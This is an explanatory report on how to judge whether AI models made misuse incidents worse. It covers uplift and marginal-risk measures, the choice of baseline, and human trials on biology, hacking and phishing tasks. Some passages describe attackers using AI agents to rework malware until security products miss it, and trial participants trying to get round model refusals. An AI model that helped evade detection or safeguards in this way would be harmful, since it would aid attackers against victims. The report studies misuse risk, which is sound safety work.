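# Did the AI model make it worse? Counterfactual tests for misuse incidents

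## What it means for a model to have made an incident worse

People have used AI models to write fraudulent emails, break into computer networks and seek help with weapons. When such a case comes to light, the victims, the model's developer, regulators and sometimes a court want to know how much of the harm to attribute to the model. This is a counterfactual question, because the answer depends on what would have happened if the attacker had not had the model. Nobody can observe that, so any answer rests on a comparison, either with people who attempted the same task without a model or with an estimate of what this attacker would have done instead.

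The models are mostly language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. They answer questions, write code and increasingly carry out long tasks as "agents" with little supervision. Some are offered through API access, so they run on the provider's servers, where the provider can log activity, refuse requests and ban users. Others are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and modify because their parameters are public.

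### Use, help and difference made

News reports on misuse tend to merge three claims: that the attacker used a model, that the model gave useful help, and that the harm would have been smaller without it. Each needs different evidence. Account records can show that the attacker used a model. An expert in the field has to read the model's answers to judge whether they were right and whether the attacker acted on them. No record of the attack can by itself show that the harm would have been smaller without the model, because that claim is about events that didn't happen.

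An attacker can use a model without getting any help from it, as when the model refuses or gives instructions that do not work. Bad advice can even reduce the harm by wasting the attacker's time. A model can also help an attacker without making the outcome worse for the victim. For example, it might draft a convincing email for a fraudster who would otherwise have copied an old one that worked just as well.

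*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's account of how attackers used its Claude models, describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to modify and redeploy the malware until the products no longer detected it. As is usual in such cases, the evidence clearly shows that the group used AI and that the AI helped, but how much difference it made is harder to establish. Anthropic itself points out that espionage groups built their own tools, and replaced them after detection, long before they had language models, and it qualifies its conclusion that such attackers can now outpace defenders with "at least in theory". The automation probably saved the group time, but that doesn't tell us how many of the stolen mailboxes the group would have reached anyway with human programmers.

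CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, opened its article on the same publication by saying that AI had removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. This is a claim about the difference AI made, and it has a basis in Anthropic's statement that lone operators had sustained campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. The claim may well be true, but it is an investigator's estimate of what would have happened without AI, and most of the detail in the case studies is about whether attackers used the model and whether it helped them.

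### Several ways of being worse

"Worse" can mean that a harm became more likely, came sooner, was larger, cost the attacker less, or could be caused by someone without the usual skills. Suppose a gang would have spent three weeks and a writer's fee on a phishing campaign, but with a model spends two days and almost nothing. If the same victims lose the same money, the attack came sooner and cost less but was no larger. The saving may still matter a great deal, because the gang can now run the campaign again the following week, and lower costs often increase the number of incidents rather than the harm from any single one.

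Developers have built some of these distinctions into their definitions. Anthropic judges the effect of AI on an attack by its speed, scale and depth. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for deciding which dangerous capabilities to track, includes a test of whether a harm is "net new", meaning that existing tools could not already produce it at that scale, for that cost and by that attacker. A harm that a state laboratory could always have caused can therefore count as new if a lone amateur can now cause it.

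Anthropic's cases suggest large gains in speed. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion, went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. Another extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. To measure how much time the agents saved, one would need to know how long the same people would have taken without them.

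A model can also help more with one part of a task than with another. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a test of one model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with separate scores for scientific accuracy and operational tradecraft. In the chemical part, the testers detected no scientific gain, but one measure of operational gain came close to their threshold for concern, a difference that a single combined score could have hidden.

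### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better, faster or more widely a person performs a task with a model than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) expresses it as a ratio:

U = performance of the human with AI ÷ performance of the human alone

A value of 1 means no gain, and a value of 5 means five times the performance. When performance is a success rate, U is the risk ratio, which is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. The ratio has no units, so researchers can compare results across tasks scored in different ways. But a larger ratio can mean fewer added successes. A rise from 1% to 5% gives a ratio of 5 and adds four successes per hundred attempts, while a rise from 40% to 60% gives a ratio of only 1.5 and adds twenty. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is undefined.

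The term "uplift" has no settled meaning. Anthropic uses it for how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. In this report, "uplift" refers only to performance, not harm.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond a stated baseline, the baseline being the situation with which one compares the model:

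marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm under the baseline

Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In a simple case, it is the number of attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds times the harm done by each success. Uplift mostly concerns the chance of success. If a model doubled the success rate at a task no one wants to attempt, it would add no marginal risk. If it left the success rate unchanged but drew in ten times as many attackers, the harm would grow tenfold and a study of uplift would not detect the increase.

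Marginal risk can be negative, because defenders use models too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment, allows for this when it reports broad agreement that the risks of open release should be judged by how far release would "increase or decrease" a risk relative to existing alternatives. The 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, keeps the comparison with existing models and other technologies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that a model that is merely "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools" does not create heightened marginal risk.

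### The choice of baseline

Neither quantity is defined until someone specifies what the attacker has in place of the model, and that choice can decide the result. The alternative could be no tools, internet search, older software, a hired expert, an earlier model or the best rival model.

Suppose unskilled fraudsters attempt 1,000 invoice frauds a year, and each success costs a victim $20,000. When they use a new model, 12% of attempts succeed, so the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.12 × $20,000, or $2.4 million a year. In the table, the number of attempts and the loss per success stay fixed, and only what the fraudsters would use without the new model changes. All the figures are invented.

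| Baseline | Success rate under the baseline | Expected yearly loss under the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1% | $0.2 million | $2.2 million | 12 |
| Internet search | 4% | $0.8 million | $1.6 million | 3 |
| Older software | 6% | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | 2 |
| An earlier model | 10% | $2.0 million | $0.4 million | 1.2 |
| Best rival model | 12% | $2.4 million | none | 1 |
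| A hired expert | 15% | $3.0 million | −$0.6 million | 0.8 |

Every row covers the same model, compared with a different alternative. Successful fraud is twelve times as high with the model as with no tools, and the same as with the best rival. Both results are correct, but they measure different effects. The top row shows how much fraudsters gain from having such a tool at all. Withdrawing this one model would have the effect shown in the rival row if every fraudster could switch to the rival (known as substitution).

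In the expert row, the model appears to make things better, but only because the comparison holds the number of attempts fixed. If an expert charges $5,000 per attempt and an attempt brings in $3,000 on average (15% of $20,000), hiring one loses money, so few fraudsters would do it. Without the model, they would use something cheaper and less effective from further up the table. The baseline has to be something the attacker could get and would have used. A model's effect therefore depends on who is using it, and one that makes no difference to a state agency with its own programmers can still help a teenager without any a great deal.

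Researchers and companies have chosen different baselines. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, an early study with 100 participants, used the internet as its baseline. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses traditional attack methods. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is based on whether a model gives novices meaningful help relative to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the baseline from changing with every release, as "the best rival model" would.

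A stricter test is whether the same harm would have been possible by any other means. Version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework reserved its critical threshold for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and based its lower thresholds on the level of uplift. A model can give a great deal of uplift over internet search and still not uniquely enable a scenario, if there is another way to carry it out.

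### The framework of Kapoor and Bommasani

Marginal-risk reasoning took its best-known form in a dispute over open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, saw researchers reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. An open language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for instance, and so can the public internet; whether the model is a threat depends on which of those two observations one stops at. The 25 co-authors borrowed from threat modelling in computer security and proposed that any analysis of misuse should go through six steps:

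1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, how an attacker would carry it out, and who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, that is, of what open models add once one has taken the existing risk and defences into account.
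5. Assess how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, including with models of their own.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The second and third steps establish the baseline, which need not be the world as it is. One can compare open release with release through an API, but Kapoor and colleagues insist that one must then examine how well the API's safeguards work, not assume that they do. The fifth step allows the answer to change over time, since a new attack may lead to a new defence.

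Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases themselves. The first was sexual images of real people made without consent. People had made these with Photoshop well before open image models existed, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 such images of women. But users could adapt open models to depict a chosen person, non-experts could then run the adapted version, and filters were easy to remove. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and the defences weak. The second case was automated discovery of software flaws, where they judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. That judgement dates from February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, so it should not be applied to the far more capable models of 2026 without fresh evidence.

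The group then graded seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. On the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk, four studies had none, two had some, and only the study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material was complete. That study had measured how common such material was beforehand and traced most of it to one family of open models. The biosecurity study made no comparison with information on the internet. The disinformation study showed that models made false content cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it, which is probably the larger expense. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily mistaken. The six incomplete studies do not settle whether open models increased the risk.

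The framework's designers acknowledged that it does not weigh risks against the benefits of release and cannot address kinds of misuse that no one has thought of. It also concerns whole classes of misuse, so it gives no direct answer about a particular attack. The gap it exposed remains, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

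### Forecasts and judgements after the event

Most of these methods are used for forecasting. To estimate what a range of attackers might do with a model before its release, a developer has to rely on proxies such as question sets, expert reviews and trials with volunteers. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, with the best supporting software available, and treats the result as a lower bound on what attackers might eventually get from them. Such a test measures what the model could contribute, not what anyone has done with it. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* concedes that the company's assessments depend on hard-to-test assumptions and cannot definitively predict misuse.

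Forecasts also tend to be worded cautiously. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. It would be wrong to cite this later as proof that a model had given such help, and worse to cite it as proof that a particular plot would have failed without that help.

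After an incident, the attacker, the target and the damage may all be known, and the provider may have a full record of the conversation, but there is no comparison case showing what would have happened without the model. There is only one attacker and one outcome, and an average from a trial can't establish whether this attacker would have succeeded alone. The probability of necessity is the chance that a harm which occurred with the model's help would not have occurred without it. The available cases are also a skewed sample. Anthropic drew one study from 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The study can show how the attackers Anthropic caught were using Claude, but it omits attackers who escaped notice and those who used another company's model or none.

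## Human trials on written and computer tasks

No one can rerun an attack without the model, but researchers can have volunteers attempt a harmless version of the same task, some with a model and some without. The method comes from medicine. Researchers recruit people with a chosen level of skill and randomly assign them to two groups. One group has a language model and the internet. The other, the internet-only group, may use search engines and websites but no language model. Everyone gets the same task and time limit, graders score the answers without knowing who had the model, and the researchers compare the averages. People who choose to use a model may differ from those who don't, for instance in skill or motivation. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, so researchers can attribute a gap to the model if it is too large to be luck.

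### How the design affects the result

A trial with novices tests whether the model can replace training they never had, while a trial with experts tests whether it can speed up or extend what they already know. There are far more novices, but *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that gains to experts matter more and will come first. Volunteers in both kinds of trial lack an attacker's motive. They work for hours or days and stop at the deadline, whereas an attacker might keep trying for a year.

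Much dangerous information is already public, so the trial includes an internet-only group to measure how much a model adds. Anthropic says a model might still help because the web is full of contradictory and misleading material, and a website can't help in real time when someone gets stuck in an unfamiliar procedure. But search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, so people in the internet-only group can get a model's help without asking for it. This leakage makes a model look less useful than it is. Suppose 5% of people succeed with the internet alone and 17% with a model. If one in five members of the internet-only group in effect uses a model, that group's success rate rises to 7.4% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 17%), and the risk ratio falls from 3.4 to 2.3.

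Researchers can block AI answers in search engines, but fewer and fewer people search without them. Anthropic openly uses a dated baseline, measuring chemical and biological uplift against the tools available in 2023.

Whether the model's safeguards are on also changes what the trial measures. With safeguards on, it measures the product as the public gets it, including refusals and the time people lose trying to get round them. That is the result needed to judge whether a particular account holder gained from a particular service. Someone deciding whether to publish a model's parameters needs a trial with safeguards off, which is closer to what an attacker could get from a stolen model, or from an open-weight model after removing its refusals.

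People also differ in how well they use a model, so training and time to practise should raise the measured effect. In most trials, people in the model group are free to ignore the model, and some do. Comparing the groups as assigned therefore measures the effect of having access to the model, which is smaller than the effect of using it well.

The grading scale can also change a trial's result. If graders give partial credit for each correct step, a trial can show a large gain even when nobody in either group has produced something that would work. Counting only perfect answers may hide real progress. Blind grading is difficult because text written with a model tends to be longer and more neatly organised, so an experienced grader may guess where it came from. Participants always know which group they are in, since there is no placebo for a language model.

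Most of these trials are small. As a rule of thumb, a trial that compares two averages has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if that difference is at least

2.8 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where s is the standard deviation of individual scores (a measure of how widely they spread) and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. With 25 people in each group, the difference has to be about 0.8 standard deviations. With groups of 12 and 6, it has to be 1.4. A small trial that finds nothing may simply have missed a moderate effect.

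### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect in a published trial of novices on computer-based biology. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which tests and supplies data for AI models, or at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They used eight sets of tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions on laboratory methods to coding problems and a virology design exercise that could take 13 hours. The model group could consult several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the trial, Claude Opus 4. All of these date from 2025 and are much less capable than the models of late 2026.

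There were 57 participants in two cohorts. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered the 206 written questions over two months. Zhang and colleagues had each of them alternate between working with and without models instead of randomising them. This removes differences in ability between the groups, but the results for six of the eight task sets come from only ten people. The other 47 participants had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Zhang and colleagues assigned them at random to one condition, and each typically did a single long task. To keep AI out of the internet-only condition, participants searched through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries, and the study platform logged every call to a model. Someone could still have used a model elsewhere, though those on the written tasks were mostly hourly staff who worked in person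 and got no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat.

After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues summarise this in their abstract as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, and Scale AI's page on the study repeats the figure. It is an odds ratio, however, not a risk ratio. The odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), so

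odds ratio = (0.17 ÷ 0.83) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 3.9

risk ratio = 0.17 ÷ 0.05 = 3.4

The first figure differs from the published 4.16 only because the two percentages are rounded. The 95% confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is also for the odds ratio. "About three and a half times as accurate" would be a better description. The error is small here because both rates are low, but it grows as tasks get easier. If 40% of people succeeded without a model, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean that 73% succeeded with one, which is less than twice as many.

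Results varied a good deal between tasks. The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect, for four of them.

| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Ratio | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (troubleshooting questions) | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 | 0.310 |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 | not tested |
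| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.9 | not tested |

Novices with models beat the experts on the first two tests, as they did on three of the four task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. The comparison therefore shows only that a novice with a model can match an expert who has less time and no model.

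Long-Form Virology was the only task set on which models did not help. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave both groups the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, much of the models' help on other task sets came from finding the relevant material, and an attacker who already has it would gain less. The evidence is thin, since only about fifteen people did the task and their instructions left out a required section.

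On most task sets, the best model working alone did better than novices working with models. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model scored 0.492 and assisted novices 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical research, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some participants were probably overruling correct answers. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, was an exception, with assisted novices scoring 0.278 and the best model alone 0.211. The trial's average is therefore not an upper limit on what an attacker could gain, since a novice who simply copied the model's answers might have done better than most of the participants.

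The models had their ordinary safeguards on. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to label participants' written comments, and 89.6% of participants gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. The abstract makes the stronger claim that 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information, but some may have had difficulty and not mentioned it. The labels also look noisy, since they show refusals by a model for 22% of the internet-only participants, who had no model to refuse them. The high scores are better evidence that the safeguards did not stop people from getting useful answers.

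### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

Two years earlier, OpenAI had run the first large trial of this kind and found a much smaller effect. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. In each group, half could use only the internet and half could also use GPT-4. Every participant did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and graded the answers blind on scales of 1 to 10. Anyone who missed an early step got no marks for the later steps that depended on it.

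With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. Participants were no faster with the model and did not find the tasks easier. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, but OpenAI noted that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only overall accuracy. The gain in completeness may be partly an artefact, because people working from websites often don't write down details that a model would include.

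The trial can't show whether experts gain more than students from GPT-4, because it can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of safeguards. The two cohorts used different versions of the model. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version, which refused in about 10% of their conversations (against 1% for the experts), and they spent time trying to get round the refusals. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

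*OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treated the result as negative. OpenAI itself concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that the trial could detect only very large effects. It also argued that conventional statistical tests have the wrong priority here, because they guard against false alarms, whereas missing a real effect is the worse error in a test meant to give early warning of a dangerous model. That is a good argument for running larger trials and publishing the whole range of plausible effects. But the difference of 0.88 points still doesn't establish an effect, and we can infer little from it about models released since.

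### Anthropic's trials with scientists

Anthropic has published more trials of this kind than its competitors, mostly in system cards, the reports on testing that developers release with new models. *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), part of the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven AI developers, listed a trial by Anthropic and none by the other six. It presumably counted only recent models, since it omitted OpenAI's trial of GPT-4. In the Anthropic trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources or a version of Claude that had its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift in Anthropic's early trials contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

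A later trial, which tested Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, used more skilled participants and a harder task. Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. They had 16 working hours over three days. Six had only the internet, and twelve also had the model without its safeguards. Graders marked each protocol against a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

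The group with Mythos Preview earned on average 0.64 of the available marks, against 0.37 for the internet-only group, a ratio of about 1.7. Anthropic describes the difference as significant. No participant in any group wrote a complete protocol. Those with the model made 4.3 critical failures on average, and the best protocol had two. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would regard an average below 1.8 as notable. The model therefore raised marks a great deal, but the risk ratio for a working protocol is undefined because nobody produced one with or without the model.

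Anthropic also had the model write five protocols by itself. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists averaged with its help. Comparisons with older models are less reliable. Ten participants using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while an earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. But the earlier group had four days instead of three to fit in their 16 hours, and participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so Opus 4.6 was not necessarily worse.

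Since then, Anthropic has moved towards exercises with small teams and weaker comparisons. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, it compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. But with only three people in the internet-only group, one unusually weak or strong chemist could change the result. In another exercise for the same model, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs without a plant specialist outscored all three pairs with one. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI tools. At eight hours a day, that is 36 times as long, or 18 times if the graders meant one person's labour, since each pair had two people working.

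This is a very large effect, but the graders only estimated the figure for working without AI, and no team did the task that way. Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. This time the specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of the nine participants rated the task impossible without the model.

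The most recent exercise tested Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November system card, in which graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days without the model. The card also reports that 13 of 16 participants on one task and 14 of 16 on another said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. The two judgements are compatible, since 16 hours is only two working days. No report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

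Such estimates are useful, but they are guesses at the counterfactual by people who have just watched the model do the work. Results from a few teams working without the model would provide a check. The method changed partly because new models score so highly on the formal tests that the scores no longer distinguish between them. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on LessWrong, complains that the assessments have become "largely vibe checks". Another outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges Anthropic to run larger human trials and commission independent risk assessments.

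The choice of baseline limits what even a larger trial could establish. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) states that the company's model could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". A trial that compares the model only with internet search can't support that claim. Testing it would require a third group using the best rival model.

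### Hacking and phishing

In hacking trials, a computer can check whether a participant has broken into a practice machine, so there is less need for graders. Meta ran an early trial in 2024 and described it in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Sixty-two of its employees, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model. But because everyone had the model on the second challenge, the trial could not separate its effect from the effects of practice and fatigue. Giving half the participants the model on the first challenge instead would have solved this problem.

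The result also dates from a time when a model could advise a hacker but do little of the hacking itself. In some of the intrusions Anthropic described in 2026, agents did nearly all the work. A trial that reflected this would compare people directing agents with people using conventional attack software, and would need to record the time taken and the number of systems breached as well as whether the attack succeeded.

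Phishing experiments usually randomise the targets instead of the attackers. Researchers prepare several kinds of phishing email, send each kind to a random group of people, and count how many click the link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues did this with 101 people in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Of the people who received generic phishing emails, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails that an AI system had researched and written for each recipient, 54% for emails by human experts, and 56% for emails written by the AI system with some human editing.

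The AI system was thus 4.5 times as effective as generic spam and no more effective than a skilled person, though click rates don't measure cost savings. The match with human experts is only approximate, because each group had about 25 people and the margin of error is around 20 percentage points either way.

This design records what potential victims do, so it measures something closer to the harm than a graded plan does. But it doesn't test attackers, because the researchers operated the AI system themselves, and an unskilled fraudster might get less out of it. A click also leads to a loss only if the victim then types in a password or sends money, and the bank or employer fails to catch it.

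### From a better plan to actual harm

A higher score on a written task shows that a model can help people overcome one obstacle, not knowing what to do. How much that adds to the harm depends on the obstacles that remain. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of would-be attackers could write a workable plan with the internet alone and 17% with a model, and that 2% of those with a workable plan could carry it out. The overall success rate would be 0.10% without the model and 0.34% with it. The risk ratio would be 3.4 for both planning and overall success, but per 10,000 would-be attackers, the model would add 1,200 workable plans and only 24 successful attacks.

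Even the ratio holds only if the people who needed a model to write the plan are as good at carrying it out as those who didn't. That seems unlikely for laboratory work, where a person who can't plan an experiment usually can't perform it either. But the model might also help with execution, which would raise the ratio. A written trial can't settle this, and the Active Site trial, which put novices in a real laboratory, found no significant gain in completing the whole procedure.

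There are other signs that information is not the main obstacle in biology. OpenAI found that a quick search already turned up step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice, while bioterrorism has remained rare. It inferred that lack of laboratory access and practical expertise were more likely to be the obstacles. Anthropic cautions that a significant gap would remain between writing a protocol, even one with a perfect score, and carrying it out, because the work is difficult for experts too. But that gap could narrow for reasons unrelated to language models. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) raises the possibility that a novice could design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out, so the novice's lack of manual skill would hardly matter.

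A plan with mistakes can still be harmful. The trials grade what people have at the deadline, but someone with more time could test the plan, find the faults and try again. A model that reduces the number of fatal errors from eight to four hasn't produced a working plan, but it may have saved the user months of trial and error. That depends on whether the user can recognise the remaining errors. Anthropic's reviewers of Mythos 5.1 observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, while others carried them forward.

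In fraud and much of hacking, the written product is the means of attack. An attacker only has to send a convincing email or run working malicious code, so a gain measured in a trial should carry over to real attacks more directly than it does in biology.

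## Human trials at the laboratory bench

Even with a correct protocol, a novice lacks tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by practice and rarely write down, such as how to keep cells free of contamination or tell by eye that they are dying. Equipment is another obstacle, because general instructions seldom match the user's machine. A novice may also miss a mistake in a model's advice, lose days to it and still not know which step went wrong.

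All this could make a model less useful at the bench than on paper. But a model that can examine a photograph and answer questions during an experiment might pass on some of the missing know-how. Testing this requires people working in a laboratory, which is slow and expensive, and few researchers have done it.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. Their task, which takes about three days, was to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, the protein from which the body makes insulin. Five people, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. Everyone could try twice.

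On the first attempt, one of the five people in the internet-only group finished, compared with three of the five in the ChatGPT group. After the second attempt, the totals were three and four, and laboratory tests found the protein in samples from two people in the internet-only group and three in the ChatGPT group. The groups are too small for these results to mean much. Even if ChatGPT made no difference, a gap in its favour at least as large as the one on the first attempt would occur by chance about one time in four. Specialists also helped anyone in either group who got stuck, so the pilot doesn't show how either group would have done without that help.

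It was more informative about how people work with a model. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often directed them to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, although participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies of this kind should not rely on formal hypothesis tests, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather researchers record in detail where participants go wrong and how the model changes what they do. This is a good way to learn why a model helps, or where a safeguard might stop it from helping. But researchers still need a comparison with enough participants to estimate how many more people succeed because of the model.

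### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the design and results. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to have access to models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet only. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

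The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Active Site blocked language models and the AI summaries in search engines for the internet-only group. Four people in that group later reported occasional use of AI tools, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Both groups could read online forums but not post questions.

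Participants attempted five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA into a ring called a plasmid (molecular cloning), and using cells to produce a virus that cannot replicate by itself (virus production). The other two were measuring tiny volumes accurately with a pipette and determining how much RNA a sample contained. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, but before they learned who had used models.

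The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if models had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the model group about 76% of the time. It does not mean there is a 76% probability that models have no effect.

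| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

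The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, against 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues state in their discussion that models improved performance. The evidence is weaker than that statement implies, because dropping people who left early can bias the comparison if having a model affected who stayed. Testing several tasks without correcting for the number of tests also makes one low P value more likely to occur by chance.

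People with models also completed cell culture about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02). This average in effect counts people who never succeeded as having taken the whole trial, so part of the six-day difference comes from more people succeeding rather than from people working faster. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps and found the model group ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than leads on 21 independent steps would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward.

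Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. They estimated that having a language model made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range and about an 86% probability that it is above 1. For the core sequence alone, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), which is higher than the observed ratio of 0.79 because it also draws on the other results. They did this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome, but it uses far more of the data. A modest benefit seems more likely than not, though the results are also compatible with no effect.

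### What the trial could have missed

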